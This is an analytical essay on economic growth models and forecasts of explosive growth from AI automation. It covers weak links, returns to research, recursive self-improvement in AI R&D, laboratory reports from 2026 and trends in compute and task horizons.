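Better technology raises $b$ directly, because the same machines produce more. Steady technical progress gives steady growth in an economy that needs workers, but it makes growth accelerate in a fully automated one, because each improvement also speeds up the building of machines. The table starts from the fully automated economy growing at 3.3%.

| Annual improvement in technology | Growth at the start | Years until growth reaches 30% |
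|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | Never |
| 1% | 4.3% | 141 |
| 2% | 5.3% | 70 |
| 5% | 8.3% | 26 |

The waits are long because technology here improves at a fixed rate. If a richer economy also spends more on research, technology improves faster as output grows, and the wait gets shorter. Erdil and Besiroglu work out when this feedback loop is strong enough to make growth hyperbolic. They write output as $A\,K^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is one if firms can copy every factory, and lower if something such as land is scarce. Let $r$ be the returns to research, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Growth accelerates if

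$$r + \beta > 1$$

When capital and research grow by 1%, output eventually grows by about $r + \beta$ per cent. If that is more than 1%, returns are increasing, and the economy can increase its inputs by even more next time. Erdil and Besiroglu take $r$ to be about 0.32, so returns are increasing for any $\beta$ above 0.68. Scarce land and materials could therefore account for almost a third of production without preventing acceleration, although they would slow it.

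### How confident the two reports are

Davidson relies both on the feedback loop that population growth once sustained and on the result that ordinary growth models typically give explosive growth once capital can replace labour. He adds that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase in the growth rate, even for someone who trusts no theory of growth.

Davidson weighs objections including the lack of explosive growth in any part of the economy so far, the limits of automation, and the growing difficulty of research. He also reports that every expert in a survey of growth to 2100 thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year. But the survey gave them only twentieth-century growth rates and didn't ask about advanced AI. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain".

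Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident, and think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even. They expect regulation to be a serious obstacle, though it would require lasting global coordination. They find many of the other objections weak because nobody has quantified them. For example, people who say that energy or land will limit growth seldom calculate whether the limit would apply at 5% a year or at 50%.

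The Foundation for American Innovation considers both reports useful thought experiments with a limited method, because it says the explosion depends on dropping labour from the formula. That claim is too strong for the formulas above, in which growth could still accelerate if labour kept a small exponent. But those formulas assume that enough machines can always make up for scarce labour. If they can't, a small amount of essential human work matters far more.

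### Weak links

An earlier generation of models shows why economists doubt that assumption. In the simplest version in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, the exponent on capital, $\alpha$, is the share of tasks that machines do. Output per person grows at the rate of technical progress divided by $1-\alpha$. If technology improves by 1.4% a year, raising the machines' share from 30% to 60% raises growth from 2% to 3.5%, and a share of 90% gives 14%. Automation has advanced for two centuries without such an acceleration in the United States, so the simple version must leave something out.

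Aghion and colleagues add an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Farming and manufacturing became very productive, so their products became cheap, and people spent a smaller share of their income on them and more on services that improve slowly. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, the effect can keep growth steady even when machines do nearly everything, and prevent an explosion when AI automates research.

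The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When it is below one, a huge supply of one task can't make up for too little of another. At an elasticity of 0.5 the arithmetic is simple. If machines do a share $a$ of the tasks and produce $x$ of each, while people produce $h$ of each remaining task, then

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{a}{x} + \frac{1-a}{h}$$

When $x$ and $h$ both equal one, output is one. As the machines' productivity grows without limit, the first term vanishes and output approaches $h/(1-a)$. If workers stay at their old tasks, $h$ remains one. Unlimited machine productivity in half the tasks then at most doubles output, and in nine tenths of the tasks it multiplies output by at most ten.

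But machines now do some of those workers' old jobs. If machines do half the tasks, each remaining task can have twice as many people, so $h$ doubles and output rises fourfold. If they do nine tenths, each remaining task can have ten times as many people, and output rises a hundredfold. The table adds an elasticity of 0.3 and shows the average growth that the larger multiples imply.

| Tasks automated | Elasticity | Multiple if workers stay | Multiple if workers move | Annual growth over 15 years, workers moving | Over 30 years |
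|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Half | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Nine tenths | 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 36% | 17% |
| Nine tenths | 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 25% | 12% |

These are upper limits, because no machine has unlimited productivity and workers who retrain may do their new jobs poorly. Even so, weak links don't rule out a burst of explosive growth if automation is fast and nearly complete. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same point in their third argument, that a lot of automation in a short period could raise output enormously even if growth later slowed.

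### Measuring past automation

Charles Jones's recent work centres on weak links. His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. According to a Chinese translation by 冷眸 (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, the published article suggests that growth could pass 5% a year if AI removes nearly all the weak links. The translation also includes Jones's disclosure that he would become a paid employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026, after completing the paper.

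Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how strongly weak links held back past growth. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in the United States in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at theirs. If businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth, because the tasks people still did would soon have limited the gains from better machines.

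Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate when machines took over each task, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point advantage of machines shrinks to 0.1 points.

Using an elasticity of 0.3, they calculate that unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, about a third of the economy by value, would raise output by only 18%. Their calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If those workers doubled the number of people in the remaining jobs, output would rise by about 48%, still much less than most people would expect from free and unlimited cognitive work. The result depends heavily on the elasticity, though. At 0.75, output would more than triple even if no workers changed jobs. The share-price formula in *Dow 36,000* was similarly sensitive to its inputs.

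Jones and Tonetti then project future growth, in a draft whose numbers they warn may change. If automation continues as it has across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both projections because automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation, but it can't become explosive until the last weak links are gone.

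If people always have to do 3% of those last tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. If machines can do all of them, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti chose these cases for illustration, because the record of past automation doesn't show which is right. Similarly, a forecaster fitting a logistic curve to early data can't reliably tell where it will level off.

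Critics also object to the fixed list of tasks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, argues that general-purpose AI will automate work sooner than Jones allows. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios that it discusses. Jones and Tonetti defend the fixed list by treating inventions as new ways to do old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

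### Clancy and Besiroglu

In Asterisk in 2023, the economist Matt Clancy and the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu argued about weak links. They assumed AI could do most or all human tasks, and defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy put the chance of such growth at 10–20%, and Besiroglu put it at 65%.

Clancy argues from the past century, when the gradual automation of docks, assembly lines and calculation didn't speed up growth. Suppose machines take over 1% of research tasks every year, which frees 1% of researchers for the rest, while each task needs 1% more hours because discoveries get harder. The two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. To speed up growth, AI would have to take over tasks much faster, or take over all of them.

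Besiroglu agrees, and expects fast automation. Past machines replaced small parts of a production process, and firms had to reorganise the rest around them. An AI that can do whatever a person can would take over many tasks at once with less disruption, and firms can buy more computing power whenever doing so is profitable. He also argues that high prices for the remaining human work would attract investment in automating it. Clancy replies that this incentive has always existed.

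Besiroglu's estimates depend heavily on the elasticity. He says that if AI could do 75% of tasks, ten times as many digital workers might match the effect of doubling all human workers. At an elasticity of 0.5, three times as many would be enough, but at 0.3 no number would be enough unless people also moved to the remaining tasks, because output could otherwise rise by at most 81%. He also claims that output could rise by one or two orders of magnitude with humans still doing a quarter of tasks. A rise of two orders of magnitude would require an elasticity of about 0.7, even if every displaced worker moved to those tasks.

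Clancy's list of obstacles includes robots, raw materials, training data, crops that take a season to grow, clinical trials and professional licences. He thinks their combined effect matters more than any one of them. Besiroglu answers that researchers could run many experiments at once instead of in sequence, and replace others with simulations. According to the podcast Epoch After Hours, any bottleneck that modellers have overlooked must already have been holding back growth, so relieving it would bring growth they hadn't counted on. This extra growth would come only if AI could relieve the bottleneck.

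Neither man could test his view, and Clancy's evidence is stronger for gradual automation than for the sudden kind Besiroglu has in mind. By the end Besiroglu considered anything between 25% and 75% reasonable, so the two were closer together than their opening numbers were.

### Five assumptions for double-digit growth

In September 2026 Moll and Imas listed five assumptions that they think must all hold for double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years.

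1. AI has to automate work quickly and across the whole economy. Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI companies extrapolate from their own workplaces, where software changes fast. The best reply is Besiroglu's, that a system able to learn any job doesn't need a separate invention for each one. And automation may not have to go very far, since growth exceeds 20% with 30% of tasks automated in a simulation described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*.

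2. People have to keep spending heavily on what AI produces. At an elasticity of 0.5, with workers staying put, making half of all tasks ten times as productive cuts their share of spending from 50% to 9%. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move to goods and services that people value because a human provides them. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that such objections underestimate AI that really can do what people do. New products could also attract spending, as they have before. A taste for human company would limit growth only if it covered a large part of what people buy.

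3. Somebody has to buy the output, and firms have to invest in producing it. Coyle notes for the Bennett School of Public Policy that almost all economic studies of AI look at its effect on productivity, and few ask what the extra output is for. Anthropic's fastest scenario also includes 12% unemployment, which would leave many households with less to spend. However, whatever firms sell becomes income for someone, and owners who don't consume it can invest it in more machines. Imas himself discussed why a collapse in demand is unlikely in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

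4. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much economic value. Jones adds that weak links make the economy more vulnerable, because damage to one essential link can stop the rest. In an economy growing at 30% a year, though, an attack that wiped out a tenth of output would cost about five months of growth. Attacks would have to be frequent, or frighten firms out of using AI, to keep growth low for long.

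5. AI has to automate research and make technology improve explosively. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with $15,000 workers is a direct counterexample, because it reaches 30% growth with no technical progress at all. Explosive technology would make fast growth much easier, but it is necessary only if AI workers turn out to be expensive.

The list is therefore slightly too strict, and it can make fast growth seem less likely than it is. The five conditions aren't independent, since AI good enough to meet the first would also help meet several others. If each were 70% likely, treating them as independent would give only a 17% chance that all five hold, which is too low. Moll and Imas's case is strongest on the first two conditions, and the short horizon strengthens it further.

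Moll has bet $40,000 on his view. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he loses if American output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. His side risks four dollars for every dollar it can win, so taking his side makes sense for anyone who puts the chance of such growth below 20%. The philosopher William MacAskill is among those who took the other side.

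### The five questions again

Growth models explain what sustains the growth rate: output is spent on machines, which produce more output. A modeller can also say what would stop this process. Pure curve-fitting explains neither, so growth models avoid its error of projecting a growth rate forward just because it has lasted.

The 1960 population formula named a cause but still failed, because it combined births and deaths into a single number that hid the coming change. The model of a fully automated economy, $Y = bK$, has the same weakness. It combines data centres, robots, hospitals and mines into one quantity of capital, which hides any job that still needs a person. Task models treat each task separately, much as the UN's demographers separated births from deaths, so their forecasts depend on which tasks people still do.

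Those tasks also determine whether there is a ceiling. The simplest models have no ceiling, and the weak-link models have one only if some essential work can never be automated. Nobody can tell from past growth whether such work exists. Land, energy and materials set further limits. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition accounts for these only in part, because it assumes that plentiful machines can make up for any shortage.

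A weakness of predicting GDP from AI's abilities is that the makeup of GDP can change. As machines make a task cheap, it counts for less in total output, so a millionfold gain in computing can have a modest effect on incomes. Models with an elasticity of substitution below one include this effect, while models in which machines replace all labour leave it out.

The growth models account for rising effort more explicitly than most old forecasts did, since investment appears in the equations and grows with output. But for explosive growth, firms would have to buy about 30% more chips, power stations and robots every year without driving up prices. Moore's law also required rising investment, but at a slower pace and from a single industry.

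These models assume a speed of automation, much as the old extrapolations assumed a growth rate. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of tasks done by people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or about 1.7% a year. For output to grow by 30% a year, that share would have to fall by at least 12% a year at an elasticity of 0.5, or 17% at 0.3, even if machines had unlimited productivity and every displaced worker found a new job. Automation would have to proceed seven to ten times as fast as it has since 1950 and continue until people had almost no tasks left.

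## Growth theory: automating research

The main reason to expect automation to go much faster than it has since 1950 is that AI may speed up its own development. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would keep improving. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and researchers now call the process "recursive self-improvement". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the latter term even where people still do most of the work.

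The idea is no longer fringe. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But AI researchers remain divided over whether such an explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

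Economists are more confident that automating production would raise growth dramatically than that automating research would. In a survey of the theory, Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to do all production would be enough to cause this rise, whereas automating research would speed it up but might not cause it alone. Whether it would depends on how quickly discoveries get harder to make.

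### The research equation

Kremer's model of early history assumed that twice as many people would improve technology twice as fast. In 1995 Charles Jones allowed for duplicated work and for ideas that get harder to find. If $A$ is the level of technology, $R$ is research input and $c$ is a constant, then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is technology's growth rate. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most one because researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by about 52%. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder research becomes as technology improves. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless research input rises.

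Now let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work an AI system can do on a given set of chips. If AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed, doubling $A$ doubles the AI workforce. Research input is then proportional to $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows if $\lambda$ is smaller. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, ten doublings of $A$ (a 1,024-fold increase) double the growth rate if $\beta$ is 0.5 and reduce it to about a third if $\beta$ is 0.75. The table assumes that efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it in a year.

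| $\lambda$ and $\beta$ | Growth rate after ten doublings | Years for ten doublings | Years for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 2.0 times the start | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | Unchanged | 10 | 20 |
| 0.6 and 0.75 | 0.35 times the start | 17.6 | 67 |

In the accelerating case the formula reaches infinity after 14.4 years.

Even a fading process can bring enormous progress if automation starts with a large jump in research input. Suppose AI systems suddenly provide 100 times as much research labour as people did. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, progress becomes 16 times as fast. With $\beta$ at 0.75, it then slows, but efficiency doubles about 27 times in nine years before progress returns to its original pace. So for the next decade, the size of the first jump could matter more than whether $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$.

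### Estimates of the returns to research

The returns to research in Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, $r$, equal $\lambda/\beta$ in this equation, so growth accelerates when $r$ is above one.

For the American economy as a whole, $r$ is far below one. Bloom and his co-authors found that research effort had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had, if anything, slowed. The growth produced by each researcher fell by more than 5% a year, so effort had to double about every 13 years to keep growth constant. With $\lambda$ set to one, they estimated $\beta$ at 3.1, which gives the $r$ of about 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu used. At that $r$, growth from a loop consisting only of research would fade almost at once. If $\lambda$ were 0.6 and $r$ were unchanged, each doubling of technology would cut its growth rate by almost 60%.

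For chip density the returns were about five, so fields differ too much for either figure to be a good guide to AI software.

Direct estimates of the returns to software research fall on both sides of one. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) and related work found returns of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a median of 1.2.

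These estimates rest on only a decade or two of records. AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. If much of it came from computing power, the returns to adding researchers alone are lower than they look. On the other hand, Ord points out that measuring efficiency leaves out improvements in AI's capabilities. An AI workforce could pursue both kinds of improvement, so he treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound.

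When research input grows steadily, the data also reveal only the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$. Values of 0.6 and 0.5 give returns of 1.2, as do values of 0.3 and 0.25. But the formula's date for infinity depends on the difference between the two exponents. If $g$ is the growth rate at the start, the wait is

$$T = \frac{1}{(\lambda-\beta)\,g}$$

In the example above, the first pair of values gives 14.4 years and the second gives 28.9. A researcher could therefore know the returns exactly and still be wrong by a factor of two about how many years away the date is.

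Forethought, the research group where Davidson now works, has estimated the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself. Its *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance at about 50% for better software, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. These are informed opinions rather than measurements. The loops that look most likely to accelerate are also slower to start, because companies have to build factories.

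### How links between sectors change the condition

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues combine such loops in one model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (April 2026). Better software helps researchers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. This is a looser definition of "explosive" than output growing by 30% a year.

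A simplified example shows how the links matter. Suppose the amount of AI research labour depends on software efficiency, on computing power per dollar and on spending. Let $r_s$ be the returns to software research, $r_h$ the returns to chip research and $f$ the share of chip research that AI does. When AI labour rises by 1%, let spending on it rise by $e$ per cent. Then growth accelerates if

$$r_s + f\,r_h + e > 1$$

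If the returns to software research are 0.8, as in the chess estimate, and spending stays fixed, software research alone can't sustain acceleration. But if the returns to chip research are five and AI does 5% of it, chip research adds 0.25, which brings the total to 1.05, just enough for growth to accelerate. Automating a small share of research in a field with high returns can therefore make up for a shortfall in software.

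Davidson and colleagues report a similar result from a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, produces infinite growth within six years.

Those six years start only once AI can do all software research, so the result isn't a forecast for 2032. The date is also sensitive to the gap between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, since halving that gap doubles the wait in the one-sector formula. The condition above also assumes that abundant AI work in some research tasks can always make up for scarce human work in the rest. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if tasks are automated fast enough. That is a reasonable answer, but the outcome then depends on an assumed speed of automation, as it does in models of production with weak links.

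### Experiments and waiting time

Researchers need computing power even if their labour is free. An AI researcher usually has to train a model to test an idea for a better training method, and a million researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to use them. Suppose experiments and labour have equal weight in research and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Unlimited labour with the same chips would then at most double research input. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, progress would speed up by only about 52%, and it would slow again as ideas get harder to find.

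The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. The number of experiments then grows along with labour, and the condition for acceleration doesn't change. This argument depends on small models being good enough for testing ideas. It fails if researchers have to test ideas near the scale of the largest models, because companies would keep using the savings to train larger ones.

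In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour could replace computing power in AI research. Their basic model implied that it readily could, but the result reversed when they allowed for the growing size of leading models. The answer thus depends on how large a useful experiment has to be, and four companies over ten years provide too little evidence to settle the question.

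Ord raises a different problem, which would remain even if chips were plentiful. Each round of improvement takes time, because somebody has to design a system, build it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. He calls this interval the generation time. Differential equations leave it out because they represent improvement as continuous.

Continuous and step-by-step versions of the same growth rule can give very different results. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate equal to its own square, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If it instead adds its square once per unit of time, it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, which is extremely fast growth but never becomes infinite. Ord proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time. This requires the generation time, or length of each round,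 to shrink towards zero fast enough, however large the gains per round are.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a model that meets this condition. In it, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI then thinks twice as fast and needs one year for the next, then six months, and the whole series ends after four years. In practice some steps can't shrink that far. Ord estimates that improving the software tools around an AI model can take seconds, improving the methods for its main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades. He expects the shorter of these feedback loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same.

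He considers it particularly plausible that progress will start at the pace set by human researchers and speed up as AI takes over their work. It would then settle at a much faster exponential rate once rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off in an S-curve.

This argument undermines any date on which a formula reaches infinity, including the one in the six-year simulation. It weakens the case for explosive growth much less, because explosive growth only requires output to grow by 30% a year, not infinitely fast. Ord himself notes that if AI sped up research by a constant factor of ten, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

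### What laboratories reported in late 2026

By late 2026 AI companies had automated enough of their work to provide some direct evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. An internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

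These facts are compatible if writing code is only part of research. Suppose coding took 40% of researchers' time and then took none. They could do 67% more of everything else, and with $\lambda$ at 0.6, progress would speed up by about 36%. The gain would be smaller if they still had to check the code or if a shortage of chips already limited experiments. An improvement of that size is easy to miss when spending and staff numbers are changing too.

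In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as claiming that the process runs on its own.

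His statement is partly compatible with the October report. AI could help with design, training data and debugging without having sped up the whole process by October, and three of the four models came out after Argon. But the two are hard to reconcile for Argon itself, because the company had credited that model's gains to other causes only weeks earlier. A safety report that sets out its findings deserves more weight than an executive's remark about his own products. Frequent releases are also weak evidence, because a company can release several versions of the same underlying work.

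Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's central estimate, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

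Outsiders can't check this properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Progress that is "twice as fast" on one index of AI capability might also be faster by a different multiple on another. In Ord's example, chess programs improve roughly linearly on the usual rating scale but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

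If the estimate is right, it shows that AI can speed up research considerably, which many sceptics doubted. But it is weak evidence on whether $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, doubling the pace takes about three times as much research input, and AI could supply much of that by taking over tasks from people. In the accelerating example above, better software alone took about seven years, or ten doublings of efficiency, to double the growth rate. A similar change in about a year more likely comes from the spread of automation and from extra chips and staff. Progress would speed up during that period even if it faded afterwards.

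Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because it extends a change in pace that METR has observed only once. Google's steady index and Anthropic's doubling also show that one company's experience is a poor guide to the industry's.

### Human research as a guide to AI research

The research equation explains why progress might accelerate, so a forecaster who uses it is doing more than extending a growth rate. But the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ come from past research by people, and the forecaster has to assume they will hold for AI researchers over many further doublings. Productivity in the American economy has doubled only about twice since the 1930s, while software efficiency in the accelerating example doubles twenty times in under eleven years.

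Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.5 for the first five doublings, after which the easier ideas run out and $\beta$ rises to 0.75. The growth rate climbs by 41% over those five doublings, and data from that period would not reveal the coming decline. The rate then returns to its initial level between three and four doublings after the change, and falls to about 30% of that level after fifteen.

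Returns to research can fall suddenly, as they did in the closely related field of processor clock speeds. An estimate of those returns based on the three decades before 2003 would have been high, but it would soon have stopped applying. The returns for transistor counts held up, however, so such a fall doesn't always happen.

Automating research could also change $\lambda$. Thousands of copies of one AI model may all have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which would lower $\lambda$, but they might also share results instantly and coordinate better than people do, which would raise it. Estimates based on human researchers provide no evidence about either effect.

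Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Whether a process will explode depends on its returns at every later level, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He would still count high measured returns as some evidence for one, and he suggests also tracking how those returns change and how far companies can shorten the generation time. He proposes that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

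## Forecasts built on AI trend lines

Some forecasters estimate the speed of automation from trends in AI itself, such as the computing power companies use to train models or the length of the tasks those models can finish. This approach is the closest to what the electricity planners of the 1960s did, because it depends on a measured growth rate continuing. Most of the AI data also cover a much shorter period than the planners' records did.

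### From AI trends to growth rates

In GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, an economy divides its output between consumption, ordinary investment and AI. Spending on AI buys chips and pays for research that improves chips and software. The resulting computing power determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available. Their work raises output, which pays for more AI. The starting values come from evidence on hardware and software, together with expert opinion. The model calculates how much investment would leave people best off over time.

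With its default settings, Epoch AI's GATE model projects world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. Growth passes 30% once AI can do 50% to 70% of tasks. The default settings imply an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, but lower values usually still produce a large acceleration within five years.

The researchers also added three assumptions that slow growth: AI companies capture only a small part of the value of their research, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never change jobs. With all three, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive at around full automation.

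GATE is least convincing on investment. Its optimal AI spending for 2025 is $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output and about 60 times what the four biggest American technology companies invested that year. The first two brakes lower this only to about 15% of world output. Epoch AI can't say what mainly explains the gap between optimal and actual spending, and takes it as some evidence that companies invest too little. That may well be true, but in GATE this money buys the digital workers, so the model's growth rates for the next few years can't be right if nobody is spending that much.

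Anthropic's three scenarios have much slower growth. Annual rates of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% would multiply output by 1.3, 1.7 and 4.2 over ten years. Even the "extreme" scenario's rate is only about half of what counts as explosive.

### A 25-fold rise every year

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the number of AI researchers the world could run is growing 25-fold a year. They multiply two annual trends, a tenfold fall in the cost of running a model of given ability and a 2.5-fold rise in the computing power available to run models.

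| Series | Recent change per year | Data behind it | Average they expect over the next decade without AI speeding up its own progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training runs | 4.5-fold rise | Since 2010 | 2.5-fold rise |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3-fold rise | About a decade | 2-fold rise |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5-fold rise | Since 2019 | 2.5-fold rise |
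| Cost of running a model of given ability | 10-fold fall | Under three years | Not projected separately |

The tenfold fall in cost has the weakest support, because it comes from comparing two prices. In late 2022 GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text), and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. MacAskill and Moorhouse add a theoretical argument that running costs halve whenever effective training compute, the product of computing power and efficiency, doubles. But in a footnote they derive a weaker link, in which effective training compute has to quadruple to halve running costs. A tenfold gain in effective training compute would then cut running costs only 3.2-fold, and the AI workforce would grow eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

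Over ten years, that is the difference between a billion-fold rise and a 95 trillion-fold one. A critic has mistakenly cited the larger number as a "conservative" forecast. It is close to the paper's aggressive scenario for the decade after AI matches human researchers, in which AI also speeds up its own software progress. In the conservative scenario, power constraints have stopped training runs from growing, and research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. The paper also does not predict that today's growth in training will last. It estimates that the largest runs can grow by another factor of 10,000 before hitting power and other limits, which would take about six years at 4.5-fold a year.

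Their conclusion requires much less than any of these totals, since they calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade takes roughly a 600-fold rise in research effort. It is harder to know what research effort achieves at a scale nobody has observed. Their main calculation uses the same research equation as the growth models, with $\lambda$ at 0.75 and $\beta$ at 2.4, and in the conservative scenario productivity then rises about 50-fold in ten years.

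A footnote gives a different curve, on which every tenfold rise in research effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort gives productivity growth of about 20% a year, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Even the 95 trillion-fold rise would give only 38% on that curve. The two curves give the same result for a small increase in today's research effort, so current data can't show which is right.

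### How long spending can keep rising

Money may limit these trends before electricity does. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested a little over $400 billion in 2025 and planned about $650 billion for 2026, a rise of roughly 60%. Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, but the total also leaves out every other company. If investment is $I$ and grows at a rate $g$, while US output is $Y$ and grows at a rate $h$, investment reaches a tenth of output after

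$$n = \frac{\ln(0.1\,Y/I)}{\ln\big((1+g)/(1+h)\big)}$$

years. With output at about $32 trillion and growing 5% a year before inflation is taken out, the answer is 3.8 years, so the companies would pass a tenth of US output in 2030. If only half of their investment is really for AI, the date moves to 2032. If the growth rate halves to 30%, it moves to 2034.

A tenth of output is more than half of everything American businesses and households now invest, so investment seems unlikely to keep growing 60% a year for long after reaching that level. That level isn't a physical limit, though, and the companies also build and sell abroad.

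Chips provide about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so if spending grows 60% a year, the computing power companies can buy roughly doubles each year. If spending grew only as fast as the economy, computing power would grow about 37% a year. Any forecast that extends current growth in computing for a decade assumes either that investors will accept spending an extraordinary share of output on AI, or that AI will start raising output substantially within about four years. If output grew 30% a year, spending on AI could also grow 30% a year without taking a larger share.

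### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR measures AI ability by how long tasks take people. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the model's time horizon. In its original 2025 paper, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

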